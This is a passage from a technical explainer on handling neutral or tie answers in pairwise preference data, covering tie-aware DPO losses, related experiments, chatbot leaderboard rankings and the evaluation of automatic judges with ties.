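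In both sets of simulations, the researchers fitted the same formulas that had generated the data, so the simulations could not reveal a false component caused by a wrong curve. To check for one, the analyst should also simulate data with no skipping and a different tie curve, then fit the mixture and estimate λ. In the example above, the estimate would be about 0.10, so an estimate of 0.10 from real data would not be evidence of skipping. Simulation is also safer than the standard likelihood-ratio test of whether λ is zero, because the usual tables assume that a parameter can fall on either side of the tested value, and λ cannot be negative.

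The last check compares h with what annotators say and do. Among neutral answers with an h of about 0.6, roughly 60% should come from annotators who give a reason other than comparing the responses and finding no winner. If only 20% do, some annotators may be hiding that they skimmed. But if most of them can name an advantage of each response, they were probably torn, and the analyst should stop calling the λ component skipping.

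## Training reward models and policies on neutral answers

Most training methods treat a neutral answer as evidence that the two options deserve equal scores, whether it comes from Marta, Idris or Joan. Training towards equal scores has worked well in experiments, but the ties in them mostly came from automatic scores, language models or the researchers' own design.

### How training uses a pair

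When an annotator prefers A, training the reward model raises A's score relative to B's, which reduces the cross-entropy loss from earlier, −ln σ(d). The developer then trains the policy to write answers that score well, usually with a penalty for moving far from a reference policy (typically the same model before this stage of training).

DPO instead treats an answer's reward as a measure of how much likelier the answer has become than it was under the reference policy:

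r(A) = β ln( π(A) / π_ref(A) )

Here π(A) is the probability that the policy writes A in response to the prompt, π_ref(A) is that probability under the reference policy, and β controls how close the policy stays to the reference. The margin d = r(A) − r(B) goes into the same loss as before.

Suppose training has doubled the probability of A and halved that of B. With β at 0.1, d is 0.1 × ln 4, or 0.14, so the model gives A a 53% chance of winning. For d to reach 1, the probability of A relative to B would have to grow by a factor of about 22,000. Small changes can produce a factor that large in a long answer, because its probability is the product of hundreds of token probabilities.

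### Half votes and dropped pairs

In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues trained reward models on people's comparisons of short clips of simulated robots and Atari games. People could prefer either clip, call the two equally good, or say that they could not compare them. The researchers gave "equally good" answers a target of 0.5 and excluded pairs that people could not compare from the training data.

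Language model developers have often avoided close pairs. Chen and colleagues mention the Qwen 2 developers as well as the Llama 3 team. The Qwen 2 developers sampled several responses to each prompt and kept only the ones that a reward model scored highest and lowest.

But close pairs can be the most useful ones to label. In *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) found that when training alternated with new rounds of annotation, labelling pairs with small margins generally worked better than labelling large-margin or random pairs. A model may give two responses similar scores because they are equally good, or because it has not yet learned why one is better. An annotator's vote is especially useful in the second case, so a small margin alone is a poor reason to drop a pair.

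### Losses that include ties

A developer can replace Bradley-Terry with a model that gives ties their own probability, instead of splitting or dropping them. Liu and colleagues did this in 2024 with the Rao-Kupper model. Guo, Yin and colleagues arrived at the same loss in *TODO* (2025), as did Chen and colleagues with DPO-RK. Chen and colleagues also built DPO-D from Davidson's model.

With the threshold t and tie parameter ν defined earlier, the losses for one pair are:

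| Method | Loss if the annotator prefers A | Loss if the answer is neutral |
|---|---|---|
| DPO-RK | −ln σ(d − t) | −ln σ(d − t) − ln σ(−d − t) − ln(exp(2t) − 1) |
| DPO-D | ln(1 + exp(−d) + ν exp(−d/2)) | ln(1 + exp(−d) + ν exp(−d/2)) + d/2 − ln ν |

Each loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the recorded answer. The final term in each neutral loss is constant when the tie parameter is fixed, so it has no effect on training. (The DPO-RK preprint prints this constant with the opposite sign.)

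To see what a tie does, take the derivative of the neutral loss with respect to d and reverse its sign. This gives the push on d:

- DPO-RK: σ(t − d) − σ(t + d)
- DPO-D: −½ × (exp(d/2) − exp(−d/2)) / (exp(d/2) + exp(−d/2) + ν)

Both expressions are zero when d is zero and otherwise have the opposite sign to d, so a tie moves the margin towards zero. If the policy has come to favour A, the update makes A less likely relative to B.

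The half-vote target does the same, with a push of ½ − σ(d). The next table compares the methods using Chen and colleagues' settings (t = ln 3 ≈ 1.10 and ν = 2), under which two equal responses tie half the time.

| d | DPO, A preferred | DPO, half votes | DPO-RK, A preferred | DPO-RK, neutral | DPO-D, A preferred | DPO-D, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
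| 1 | 0.27 | −0.23 | 0.52 | −0.37 | 0.38 | −0.12 |
| 2 | 0.12 | −0.38 | 0.29 | −0.67 | 0.27 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 0.02 | −0.48 | 0.05 | −0.94 | 0.12 | −0.38 |

DPO-RK, DPO-D and half votes all treat a tie as evidence that the two responses are equally good. DPO-RK pushes their rewards together most strongly, DPO-D least strongly, and half votes fall in between.

The result also depends on the tie parameter, which Chen and colleagues fixed in advance. With their value, the DPO-RK loss for the running example of 42, 30 and 28 is lowest at d = 0.43 and the DPO-D loss at d = 0.56. Estimating the parameter from the same votes gives 0.31 and 0.41 instead. Under the fixed setting, equally strong responses would tie half the time, so when only 30% of answers are neutral, the fitted difference in strength is larger to account for some of the shortfall. A developer with real neutral answers should estimate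 the parameter or at least try several values.

Published settings for θ = exp(t) differ widely. Liu and colleagues preferred 5, Chen and colleagues used 3, and Guo and colleagues used about 1.65. At these values, two equal responses would tie 67%, 50% and 24% of the time, respectively.

### Experiments with translation and summaries

Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to translate Chinese and French into English. For each source sentence they generated 32 translations and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure that compares a translation with a reference translation. The highest- and lowest-scoring translations formed a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair. This gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind for Chinese and 800 for French.

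Chen and colleagues also trained a smaller model to summarise Reddit posts. People had picked a winner in every pair of summaries, so the data had no ties. To create some, they first trained a model on all the pairs with ordinary DPO. For each post, they then relabelled the pair with the smallest margin under that model as a tie, which produced about 14,000 ties.

Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO's training data, with one response still marked as the winner, lowered performance on all three tasks. DPO-RK and DPO-D, trained on the same clear and tied pairs, performed about as well as DPO trained only on clear pairs and kept the policy closer to the reference policy. Chen and colleagues measured this distance as the KL divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of an output's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference, averaged over the policy's own outputs.

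Ties keep the policy close to the reference because of how DPO defines reward. A reward margin of zero means that the probabilities of A and B have changed by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. If the reference policy was three times as likely to write A as B, the ideal policy is too. The effect was especially strong in translation, where half of the pairs were ties. DPO-RK and DPO-D also performed better than DPO without ties at a given distance from the reference, so the benefit did not come only from staying closer to it.

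Chen and colleagues then tested the Chinese translation models on new pairs, classifying each pair as a tie or a win according to the most probable outcome. These are the results with β at 0.1, where ± gives the standard deviation:

| Training | Margin on clear pairs | Margin on tied pairs | Clear pairs classified correctly | Tied pairs classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 ± 12.0 | 0.7 ± 13.2 | 87.1% | 33.1% |
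| DPO, tied pairs added as wins | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 0.4 ± 4.8 | 72.0% | 62.1% |
| DPO-RK | 2.9 ± 4.3 | 0.0 ± 1.3 | 74.5% | 71.7% |
| DPO-D | 4.6 ± 5.8 | 0.0 ± 2.0 | 79.6% | 67.9% |

(The first three rows use the Rao-Kupper probabilities to classify pairs, and the last uses Davidson's.)

A model trained with DPO on only the clear pairs typically gave one translation in a tied pair a large margin over the other. The average margin across tied pairs was near zero only because large margins in opposite directions cancelled out. Dropping ties from training therefore does not make a model neutral about close pairs.

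The classification test was probably easier than real use, because its new pairs had only the largest or smallest differences in BLEURT, while real data contain many pairs in between. The main comparison also leaves out the half-vote target. Half votes pull the two rewards together more strongly than DPO-D but less strongly than DPO-RK, so they might have worked about as well as either, and the simpler loss would then be sufficient.

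None of these ties was a person's neutral answer. Two translations can get the same BLEURT score while making different mistakes, and a translator might find one mistake much worse. In the summarisation task, the tie label replaced a winner that a person had chosen. The experiments show that the new losses work when outputs are close by an automatic measure. Of the meanings a neutral answer can have, this closeness is nearest to indifference or indistinguishability. The conference version by Chen and colleagues (2025) also reports improvements over DPO in translation and mathematical reasoning.

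### Experiments with chatbot responses

Guo and colleagues took their ties from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored chatbot responses on qualities such as helpfulness and truthfulness. Two responses with the same overall score counted as tied. In one example, both responses correctly describe the career of the ballet dancer Ninette de Valois and score 8.5. One adds "Confidence: 95%", and a widely used version of the dataset marks that response as the winner. DPO would therefore train the policy to prefer it despite the tie.

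Guo and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 pairs with 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% ties, and trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They report that TODO consistently predicted preferences better than DPO on 1,500 new pairs from UltraFeedback and on RewardBench, a separate test of reward models. TODO also did better on MT Bench, where GPT-4 scores a model's answers to open-ended questions.

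Some of this improvement may not come from the ties. TODO also beat DPO on data without ties, where the two losses differ only in that TODO subtracts t from the margin, so a preferred response has to win by more. Guo and colleagues suggest that this protects against noisy labels. Measuring the value of the ties themselves would require training TODO on the same clear pairs with and without ties added, and comparing the results.

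The accuracy test cannot show whether TODO detects ties, either. Every test pair had a winner, and a prediction counted as correct if the model gave a win for that response the highest probability of the three outcomes. Under the Rao-Kupper model, a tie can be the most probable outcome only if θ is above 2. With θ at 1.65, even two equal responses each have a 38% chance of winning and a 24% chance of tying, so the model would never predict a tie.

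Liu and colleagues asked two open language models whether the two responses in each pair from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences, were equally good. Out of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama 3 labelled 847 as ties and Qwen 2 labelled 3,553. This fourfold difference shows how much the number of ties depends on the labeller's standard. To give the ties more influence, Liu and colleagues trained on smaller sets with varying proportions of ties, and judged the results with whichever model had not labelled them.

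Policies trained with the tie loss won more often against policies trained with ordinary DPO as the proportion of ties rose, and they won clearly more than half the time when every pair was a tie. Liu and colleagues took this as evidence that learning from ties improves the reward model, but a policy trained only on ties should never change. DPO starts with the policy identical to the reference, so every margin is zero, and the tie loss has no gradient at zero. The wins in the all-ties case therefore mean that the starting model was better than one that DPO had trained to pick winners between equally good responses. This is useful evidence that forcing preferences between such responses does harm, but the policy trained only on ties learned nothing from them.

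Liu and colleagues also tried to correct reward models trained on forced choices, which underestimate strength differences if annotators with no preference choose either response with equal probability. A direct correction sets the chance of a vote for A to the probability that A wins plus half the probability of a neutral answer. As printed, however, their algorithm enlarges the model's difference before fitting it to the forced votes, which would shrink the learned difference further. In the running example, it would learn 0.256, while ordinary Bradley-Terry would learn 0.282 and the true value is 0.311.

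Their small test model's accuracy at predicting winners rose from 53% to as much as 60%. But accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, so the gain does not show that the estimated differences became more correct. Any correction also needs a value for the threshold, which cannot be estimated from forced choices.

### Ties that remove shortcuts

Researchers can also construct ties to stop a model from relying on the wrong features. For example, if better answers are usually longer in the training data, a reward model may learn to reward length. Training on tied pairs of equally good answers with different lengths counteracts this, because the model can score them equally only by giving length less weight.

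*Tie Training Can Make DPO/RLHF-Trained AIs Generalize Better*, a post about a 2026 conference paper, describes a test with invented hotels. A 1-billion-parameter model had to recommend one of two hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which was better, while details such as the street number did not matter but were almost perfectly correlated with quality in the training data. The researchers added ties to ordinary DPO and picked the "winner" of each at random, which on average has the same effect as half votes. They then tested the model with the correlation kept, removed and reversed:

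| Training data | Kept | Removed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear preferences only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With ties that differ little in irrelevant details | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With ties that differ greatly in irrelevant details | 92% | 83% | 87% |

Some of the improvement could have come from the ties being extra data. But both sets of ties made up the same share of the training data, and the ties with larger differences helped much more when the correlation was reversed. In a related experiment with a small neural network, accuracy on reversed correlations stayed at about 25% when the number of clear preferences increased from 2,000 to 128,000. Making ties a quarter of the training set raised accuracy to around 70% once the set was large enough.

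The post argues that irrelevant features are especially likely to sway the judge when two responses are nearly equal. Requiring annotators to pick the slightly better response in each of these pairs could therefore strengthen the habit that the ties were meant to remove.

In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) study how to choose ties when there are too many to train on. The update from a tie is proportional to tanh(d/2), where d is the tie's margin, so a tie whose margin is already zero changes nothing. Under some simplifying assumptions, they prove that a developer who knows only the margins should pick the ties with the largest absolute margins. They report that targeted selection reduced reliance on irrelevant features about as much as random selection did, while using fewer ties.

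Selecting the ties with the largest margins is risky when the ties are people's neutral answers. A large margin on a tie that researchers constructed shows that the model is wrong, because they know the two responses are equally good. But when Karim presses "tie", a large margin may mean that he never read the pair, and this rule would fill the training set with such answers.

Joan's ties could also remove the model's preference for correct answers. Suppose two legal answers have the same length and style, but only one is correct, and Joan calls them a tie because she doesn't know the law. The model can make their scores equal only by giving accuracy less weight, through the same mechanism that removes a preference for length. In the discussion below the post, the researchers accept a related limit, that tie training can't do better than the best available judgment of which responses are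 equally good.

### Both good and both bad

Every method so far pulls the two scores together without constraining how high they are. A reward model could fit a tie between two terrible answers by giving both a score of 10. DPO has the same problem, because the policy can make both answers more likely while keeping the ratio of their probabilities unchanged.

A "both bad" label can supply the missing level. Let c again be the lowest acceptable score. The developer can add the loss −ln σ(c − s_A) − ln σ(c − s_B), which pushes each score down. If c is 0 and the scores are 2 and 1, the pushes are −0.88 and −0.73. At scores of −3 and −1, they shrink to −0.05 and −0.27. For "both good", reversing the signs inside the brackets makes the loss push the scores up. The developer can still use the usual comparison loss for a separate vote on which answer is less bad, so two bad answers don't have to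 be treated as equal.

Lowering both answers' probabilities in a policy is harder to justify than lowering their scores in a reward model. The lost probability has to go to other answers, and the label doesn't indicate which ones. The policy might start refusing the question or write something worse. A reward model avoids part of this problem because the policy still has to find an answer that scores well.

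*When Labelers Stay Silent*, a 2026 ICML paper, lets labellers declare a tie when they cannot reliably tell two responses apart, and sorts the ties into "both good" and "both bad". It trains the policy with objectives meant to move it towards high-reward responses while limiting unreliable updates that would shift it arbitrarily. The paper claims that small models that can declare ties provide better supervision than large models or human experts who must always choose, provided the ties are properly modelled. It concludes that respecting a labeller's limits matters more than having a more capable labeller.

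The result is plausible, since forced guesses add noise and Liu and colleagues' experiment suggests that such labels can make a policy worse. But the comparison changes the labeller, the response options and the training objective at once. The conclusion about capability depends on how a large labeller performs when it can also declare ties. If it then beats the small one, capability still matters, and the practical lesson is to offer every labeller that option. The small labeller should also be tested with its ties dropped, because abstaining on hard pairs leaves cleaner votes even if the ties are not used in training.

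The claim also seems more likely to hold when a neutral answer reflects indistinguishability than when it reflects lack of knowledge. A small model that cannot tell which of two polite emails reads better may be right to call them equal. But if it cannot tell which of two proofs contains an error, the tie gives little information about the proofs, and a more capable labeller would help.

### Matching the signal to the process

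If a project knows why its annotators gave neutral answers, it can use a different training signal for each reason:

| Process | Training signal | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference or indistinguishability | Pull d towards zero | Tested, mostly on ties from automatic scores, language models or the researchers' design |
| Both options bad | Lower both scores, and ask separately which is less bad | *When Labelers Stay Silent* reports gains for a method that sorts ties into good and bad; the separate question is an argument |
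| Lack of knowledge | No gradient, or a new label from someone who knows | Argument |
| Unclear criteria | No gradient until the instructions are clear | Argument |
| Conflict | Ask which criterion comes first, or predict a spread as well as an average | Partly tested, in simulations and on disagreement between annotators |
| Effort saving | Reduce the gradient by the probability that the annotator skipped | Tested on simulated questionnaires; an argument for reward models |

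When a neutral answer means indifference, half votes are a reasonable starting point. When it means indistinguishability, a tie model is closer to what the annotator reported, because it predicts neutral answers even when d is somewhat above or below zero. If differences are small but visible, annotators can report their size without a tie button. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) proposes asking annotators which of two preferences is stronger. If they prefer A to B more strongly than C to D, training requires the margin for A over B to be at least as large as the margin for C over D.

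Chittepu and colleagues first tested this with comparisons derived from UltraFeedback scores. One way of choosing the comparisons raised accuracy on new pairs by about eight percentage points over the nearest alternative, though it lost some accuracy on strong preferences in exchange for getting weak ones right. The method still requires a winner in every pair, so it suits annotators with weak preferences better than those with none.

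When an annotator answers neutrally because the criteria conflict, a target of zero adds an assumption that the annotator never expressed. Idris saw an advantage of 1.0 for A on coverage and 0.9 for B on clarity. If a reward model adds up weighted features, it can score the two responses equally only by giving clarity 1.11 times the weight of coverage. Idris had no such ratio in mind. A preference for A would only have put an upper limit on that ratio, so treating his tie as equality assumes more about his values than a vote would have.

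The developer can therefore get a better signal by asking the annotator which quality matters more here, then training on the resulting preference with the criterion written into the prompt so that the model does not apply it everywhere. If nobody can supply a criterion, the reward model can predict a range of rewards for each answer, as Zhang and colleagues' model does with a mean and a variance. But their model learned from disagreement between people, and a wide range would mean something different for one torn annotator. Flanigan and Si's simulations showed that reports of conflict can help a program learn someone's priorities, but their program was given all the relevant features in advance.

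If Joan answers neutral because she lacks the knowledge to judge, her answer should contribute no gradient, because even a weak pull towards zero teaches the model that the difference she missed does not matter. The pair can still be kept, and it is a good candidate for expert review, especially if other annotators also say they cannot judge it.

To account for annotators who answer neutral to save effort, the developer can multiply the loss for each neutral answer by 1 − h, as in the mixture model, where h is the probability that the annotator skipped the comparison. Estimating h from response times, planted pairs and the annotator's history is safer than estimating it from the reward model's own d. If h is estimated from d and the model wrongly favours A by a wide margin, the ties that contradict it will get a high h, and their low weight will keep them from correcting the error.

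A project that collects reasons for neutral answers could test these signals by training one reward model with every neutral answer counted as half a vote for each side, another with the neutral answers dropped, and a third with the signals in the table. Experts would then judge new pairs, including some that ordinary annotators had marked neutral, and the project would count how often each model picked the experts' winner. If two models disagree on 10% of the pairs and one is two percentage points more accurate overall, about 2,600 expert judgments would give a 90% chance of detecting the difference.

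## Ranking models and testing automatic judges with neutral answers

Developers also use pairwise votes to find out which of several chatbots is best, and some of those votes are neutral. How an analyst treats the neutral votes can change which chatbot ranks first.

### A ranking that depends on the neutral answers

Suppose annotators compare three chatbots, X, Y and Z, and judge each pair 10,000 times:

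| Pair | First wins | Neutral | Second wins | First's share, neutral dropped | First's share, half votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 3,500 | 3,000 | 3,500 | 50% | 50% |
| X and Z | 6,500 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 72% | 70% |
| Y and Z | 4,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 80% | 65% |

X and Y win equally often against each other, so their ranking depends on how each does against Z. Among people who named a winner, 80% preferred Y to Z and about 72% preferred X to Z. But half of the answers comparing Y and Z were neutral. Counting each neutral answer as half a win for each model lowers Y's share to 65% and barely changes X's, so X ranks above Y.

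Fitting one set of strengths to all three pairs, with Z fixed at 0, gives:

| Treatment | X | Y | First place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half votes | 0.77 | 0.70 | X |
| Neutral answers dropped | 1.06 | 1.17 | Y |
| Rao-Kupper, a threshold for each pair | 0.87 | 0.88 | Too close to call |

Collecting more votes would not help. In each of the first two rows, the gap between X and Y is already at least four times its standard error. An analyst could therefore use the same file to report either X or Y as significantly better.

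The order changes because the neutral answers are unevenly spread across pairs. Splitting them multiplies the distance between a model's win share and one half by 1 minus the neutral share, so Y's lead over Z shrinks by half and X's lead by a tenth. If every pair had the same neutral share and the same number of judgments, all the leads would shrink by the same factor and the order would not change.

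The right order depends on why annotators answered neutral. If Y and Z share a base model and often write nearly the same response, the neutral answers are good evidence that they are close. If Y and Z both write very long responses and annotators answered neutral without reading them, it makes more sense to drop the neutral answers.

The top ranks of real leaderboards can be just as fragile. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* finds that removing 0.003% of the votes can change the first-placed model on Chatbot Arena. This is a worst case, because the method searches for the votes whose removal most affects the ranking. But roughly a third of the site's votes are neutral, and changing how they are encoded affects all of them at once.

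### How the public arena calculates its ratings

Chiang and colleagues code each vote as a number between 0 and 1, which allows for ties, although their paper deals mainly with wins and losses. Because the site shows some pairs of models more often than others, they divide each vote's weight by the probability of showing that pair, so a vote on a pair shown four times as often counts a quarter as much. Their confidence intervals remain valid even when the Bradley-Terry formula does not describe the votes exactly, but they cover only chance variation, not the choice of what value to give a neutral vote.

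LMArena introduced its open-source package *Arena-Rank* as the code behind all of its leaderboards. The package reweights votes so that models with few battles are treated fairly, and its introductory example fits a basic Bradley-Terry model. The older ranking code quoted in *Human level representation?* used 0.5 for both "tie" and "both bad". *Arena-Rank* probably does the same, but anyone relying on this would need to check the public code.

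Scoring a "both bad" vote as 0.5 for each model pulls their ratings together, so a weaker model's rating goes up when a voter decides that it and a better model both failed.

Arena, as the company now calls itself, has also changed how it reports ranks. Each model gets a raw rank based on its score, plus a "rank spread" from the best to the worst position that all the models' confidence intervals allow. Arena describes models with overlapping positions as tied, regardless of how often voters press "tie". The spread also doesn't show whether the ranking depends on how tie votes are encoded. For the three chatbots above, the 95% intervals for X and Y do not overlap whether tie votes are counted as half votes or dropped, but the order of X and Y reverses between the two methods.

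The ranking algorithm also affects the results. In *Ranking Unraveled*, Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2025) count a tie as half a win and apply four algorithms to the same votes. On 244,978 Chatbot Arena battles, the Bradley-Terry ranking correlated at 0.94 with Elo's but only 0.81 with Glicko's. On a smaller dataset in which every model had about the same number of battles, the correlations were 0.95 and 0.99, respectively. An analyst testing how the encoding of ties affects a ranking should therefore keep the algorithm and the set of battles fixed.

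### A ranking model with structured ties

An analyst can model when neutral votes occur instead of assigning each one a value. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* starts from the Rao-Kupper model with a single shared threshold. On Chatbot Arena's votes, this model had prediction errors of about 10% to 20%.

The framework gives each pair of models its own threshold. Estimating these separately would take 4,950 numbers for 100 models, and many pairs have few votes. The framework therefore builds the thresholds from a few numbers per model. In the simplest version, each model has one number g, and the threshold for a pair is the sum of the two:

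t for X and Y = g_X + g_Y

The three chatbots have thresholds of 0.62 for X and Y, 0.24 for X and Z, and 1.30 for Y and Z. Solving the three equations gives g values of −0.22 for X, 0.84 for Y and 0.46 for Z, so comparisons with Y get the most neutral answers for a given closeness in strength. With three chatbots, some set of g values will match any three thresholds, so the match is not evidence for this way of modeling them. A good fit with 100 chatbots would be evidence, because 100 g values would have to match the thresholds of thousands of pairs.

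Using several numbers per model can also account for some effects specific to one pair, such as Milan and Barcelona in the Vienna survey. The paper reports that the structured thresholds fit the Arena votes significantly better than a single threshold.

This is a good reason to use such a model for predicting ties, but a weaker reason to trust the resulting order, because Y's high g could mean that its answers resemble the answers they are compared with or that they are too long for voters to read.

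### Why agreement rates mislead

Developers often test an automatic judge by counting how often it gives the same answer as people. This count is hard to interpret when people can answer neutral but the judge can't. Suppose people pick a winner in 70 of 100 pairs and call the other 30 neutral. Judge 1 must always name a winner, and it matches people on 60 of the 70. Judge 2 can answer neutral, and it matches people on 45 of the 70 and on 20 of the 30 neutral pairs.

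| Pairs included | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 60% | 65% |
| The 70 with a human winner | 86% | 64% |

Judge 1 could not have scored more than 70% on the full set. Leaving out the neutral pairs is fairer to Judge 1, but it gives Judge 2 no credit for recognising them. A developer who needs to know which answer to ship might reasonably prefer Judge 1, while one who wants to find pairs that need another look might prefer Judge 2.

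Now suppose the people had to choose but the judge may answer neutral. On the 30 pairs where people have no preference, their votes are random. A judge that correctly calls all 30 neutral matches none of these votes, while a judge that guesses matches about 15. Giving half a point for each neutral answer makes the two judges' scores equal on average, so forced human votes still can't be used to test whether a judge identifies ties.

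Even when people and the judge have the same answer options, a single agreement rate can fail to reveal that the judge is useless. If people answer neutral on 60% of pairs, a judge that always answers neutral agrees with them 60% of the time. A table of all nine combinations of human and judge answers (A, neutral, B) shows that this judge never answers A or B.

### Calibrating a judge's ties

Researchers who test automatic measures of translation quality, called metrics, had the same difficulty. People often give two translations the same score. A metric that calculates scores to several decimal places almost never does, while a language model asked for a whole number often does.

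For years, the usual way to compare a translation metric with human judgments was Kendall's tau, which counts the pairs of translations that both put in the same order and subtracts the pairs they put in opposite orders. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) shows that the existing variants of tau handle ties badly and that a metric can exploit ties to improve its result. When researchers calculate tau for each source sentence and average the results, tau is undefined for any sentence whose translations all get the same score from the metric. If the average skips those sentences, a metric can improve its result by giving constant scores wherever it would otherwise do badly.

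Deutsch and colleagues replace tau with a simple accuracy:

accuracy = (pairs in the same order + pairs that both call tied) / all pairs

They combine it with a procedure called tie calibration, so that metrics with fine-grained scores can predict ties too. The procedure treats two scores as tied if they differ by no more than some amount ε, and looks for the ε that gives the highest accuracy. Here is an invented example with five pairs:

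| People say | Metric's score for A minus B |
|---|---|
| A better | +9 |
| A better | +1 |
| Tie | −2 |
| Tie | +3 |
| B better | −6 |

With ε at 0, the metric predicts no ties and gets three of the five pairs right. At 3, it gets both ties right but the second pair wrong, for an accuracy of 80%. At 6, it also wrongly predicts a tie for the last pair, and accuracy falls back to 60%. The best ε is therefore 3. Each metric gets its own ε, so it doesn't matter whether scores run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100.

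Deutsch and colleagues argue that this makes the comparison fairer between metrics that predict ties and metrics that don't. Searching for ε on the same pairs used in the final test can somewhat inflate a metric's measured accuracy, and fine-grained scores give the search more candidate values. A developer who adopts the method for a language-model judge should pick ε on one set of pairs and measure accuracy on another.

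Calibration also treats every human tie as a judgment that the two answers are equally good. If Joan calls two legal answers tied because she knows no tenancy law, the judge is rewarded for calling them tied too, even if one misstates the law. The calibration set should exclude pairs that people could not judge.

Later work on translation metrics extends the idea from single translations to whole systems. The WMT shared task, a yearly competition for metrics, used to check only whether a metric and people preferred the same system. *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation* (2024) objects that this ignores how confident either preference is, and proposes Soft Pairwise Accuracy. For each pair of systems, a statistical test gives one p-value from the human scores and another from the metric's scores, and the metric earns

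1 − |human p-value − metric p-value|

Suppose the p-values are 0.45 and 0.55, so the human scores slightly favor one system and the metric's scores slightly favor the other. The old measure gives the metric 0 for this pair, and the new one gives 0.90. If the p-values are 0.02 and 0.98, the two preferences are strong and opposite, and the new measure gives the metric 0.04. WMT made the new measure its official one for comparing systems in 2024. It needs no threshold for ties, but the p-values depend on how much text people scored, so a near-tie may just reflect a small sample.

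### Letting people mark every reasonable answer

Tie calibration requires human tie labels, which forced-choice annotation doesn't provide. Guerdan and colleagues proposed letting people mark every answer they find reasonable, and also studied how this changes the choice of judge.

Their main experiment used ratings of toxic language, not pairwise preferences. In an invented example of how the choice can go wrong, 60 of 100 comments are clearly harmless, 10 are clearly toxic and 30 could reasonably be called either. People who have to choose mostly answer "not toxic" for the 30. A website wants to hide any comment that at least half of people think could reasonably be called toxic, so it should hide 40.

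| Judge | Comments it calls toxic | Agreement with forced answers | Correct decisions for the website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | The 10 clear cases | 100% | 70% |
| Judge 2 | The 10 clear cases, the 30 unclear ones and 5 harmless ones | 65% | 95% |

The forced answers favour Judge 1 because it resolves unclear cases as people do when they have to choose, but Judge 2 is much better for the website's purpose.

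Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial language models as judges on Civil Comments, a dataset of online comments. In the first version of their paper, from March 2025, the usual validation methods selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one chosen by a method that allowed for several reasonable answers. This result shows the problem can be large, but it comes from one property of one dataset. The method also assumes that everyone who finds the same answers reasonable for a comment has the same chances of picking each one when forced to choose.

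Adding a "maybe" option would collect the same information if people always chose it when they found both "yes" and "no" reasonable. In a pairwise task, though, letting annotators mark several answers might reveal more than a single neutral button. Marta could mark only "tie", Idris could mark both A and B, and Joan could mark all three. A small pilot could test whether annotators would use the boxes this consistently.

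### Ties that come from reading only the top answer

An automatic judge's neutral answer may come from the software that reads its output. When a language model scores a response from 1 to 9, it gives each possible score a probability. The usual software keeps only the most probable score. If that score is the same for both responses, the software records a tie, even when the full probabilities favour one of them.

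*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) illustrates this with two short stories. The most probable score is 5 for both, so comparing those scores gives a tie. Comparing the probability-weighted averages gives a winner, because one story averages 3.84 and the other 3.31.

They compared the two readouts on RewardBench, which has 2,985 pairs with a known preferred response. A correct winner earned one point and a tie earned half a point. These are the results when the judge scored each response separately, without writing out its reasoning first:

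| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ties when using the top score | 17% | 35% |
| Accuracy of the average score on those ties | 72% | 69% |
| Overall accuracy, top score | 84.0% | 72.2% |
| Overall accuracy, average score | 88.0% | 79.3% |

The ties account for nearly all of the improvement. For GPT-4o, replacing 0.5 points with 0.72 on 17% of the pairs adds 3.7 percentage points, and the actual gain was 4.0. For Llama, the same calculation gives 6.7, and the actual gain was 7.1. Across all the judges and settings in the study, the average did better in 92 of 120 comparisons.

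When GPT-4o's scoring scale went from 1–9 to 1–99, ties between top scores rose from 17% to 20%, but ties between averages rounded to whole numbers fell from 16% to 3%.

Every pair in RewardBench has a winner, so a tie is never the correct answer. The results therefore show that many top-score ties hide a useful preference, but not that a good judge would never tie. Better evidence comes from MT-Bench, where Wang and colleagues averaged several people's votes on each pair and measured how far the judge's preference was from that average. They included pairs on which people disagreed, and GPT-4o's mean squared error still fell from 0.145 with the top score to 0.097 with the average score.

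Asking a judge to compare two responses instead of scoring each one creates another kind of artificial tie. Developers usually run the judge twice, once with each response first. Suppose the judge gives A a 90% chance of being better in one order and a 40% chance in the other. Keeping only the more likely winner from each run gives one vote for A and one for B, which the software counts as a tie. Averaging the probabilities instead gives A a 65% chance of being better.

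The extra information can disappear if the judge writes out its reasoning before answering, because the written argument nearly settles the verdict before the model gives it. When GPT-4o chose between two responses on RewardBench, the average spread of its answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.065 without written reasoning and 0.002 with it. Running the judge several times with varied reasoning might recover some of the spread, but would take more computation.

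Two average scores are almost never exactly equal, so a developer who wants the judge to recognise close pairs still needs a threshold for how close the averages must be. Tie calibration can set this threshold using pairs that people compared carefully and called equal. The judge then answers neutral when its two averages are close, rather than when two rounded scores happen to match.

### What an evaluation report should state

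A reader can check the effect of neutral answers only if the report gives enough detail. For the three chatbots, the entry might look like this:

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| The options, in the words annotators saw | "X is better", "Y is better", "I can't name a better one" |
| How often annotators used each neutral option, for each pair of models | 30% for X and Y, 10% for X and Z, 50% for Y and Z |
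| The encoding behind the main ranking | Half a vote for each side, which puts X first |
| The result under at least one other encoding | Dropping neutral answers puts Y first |

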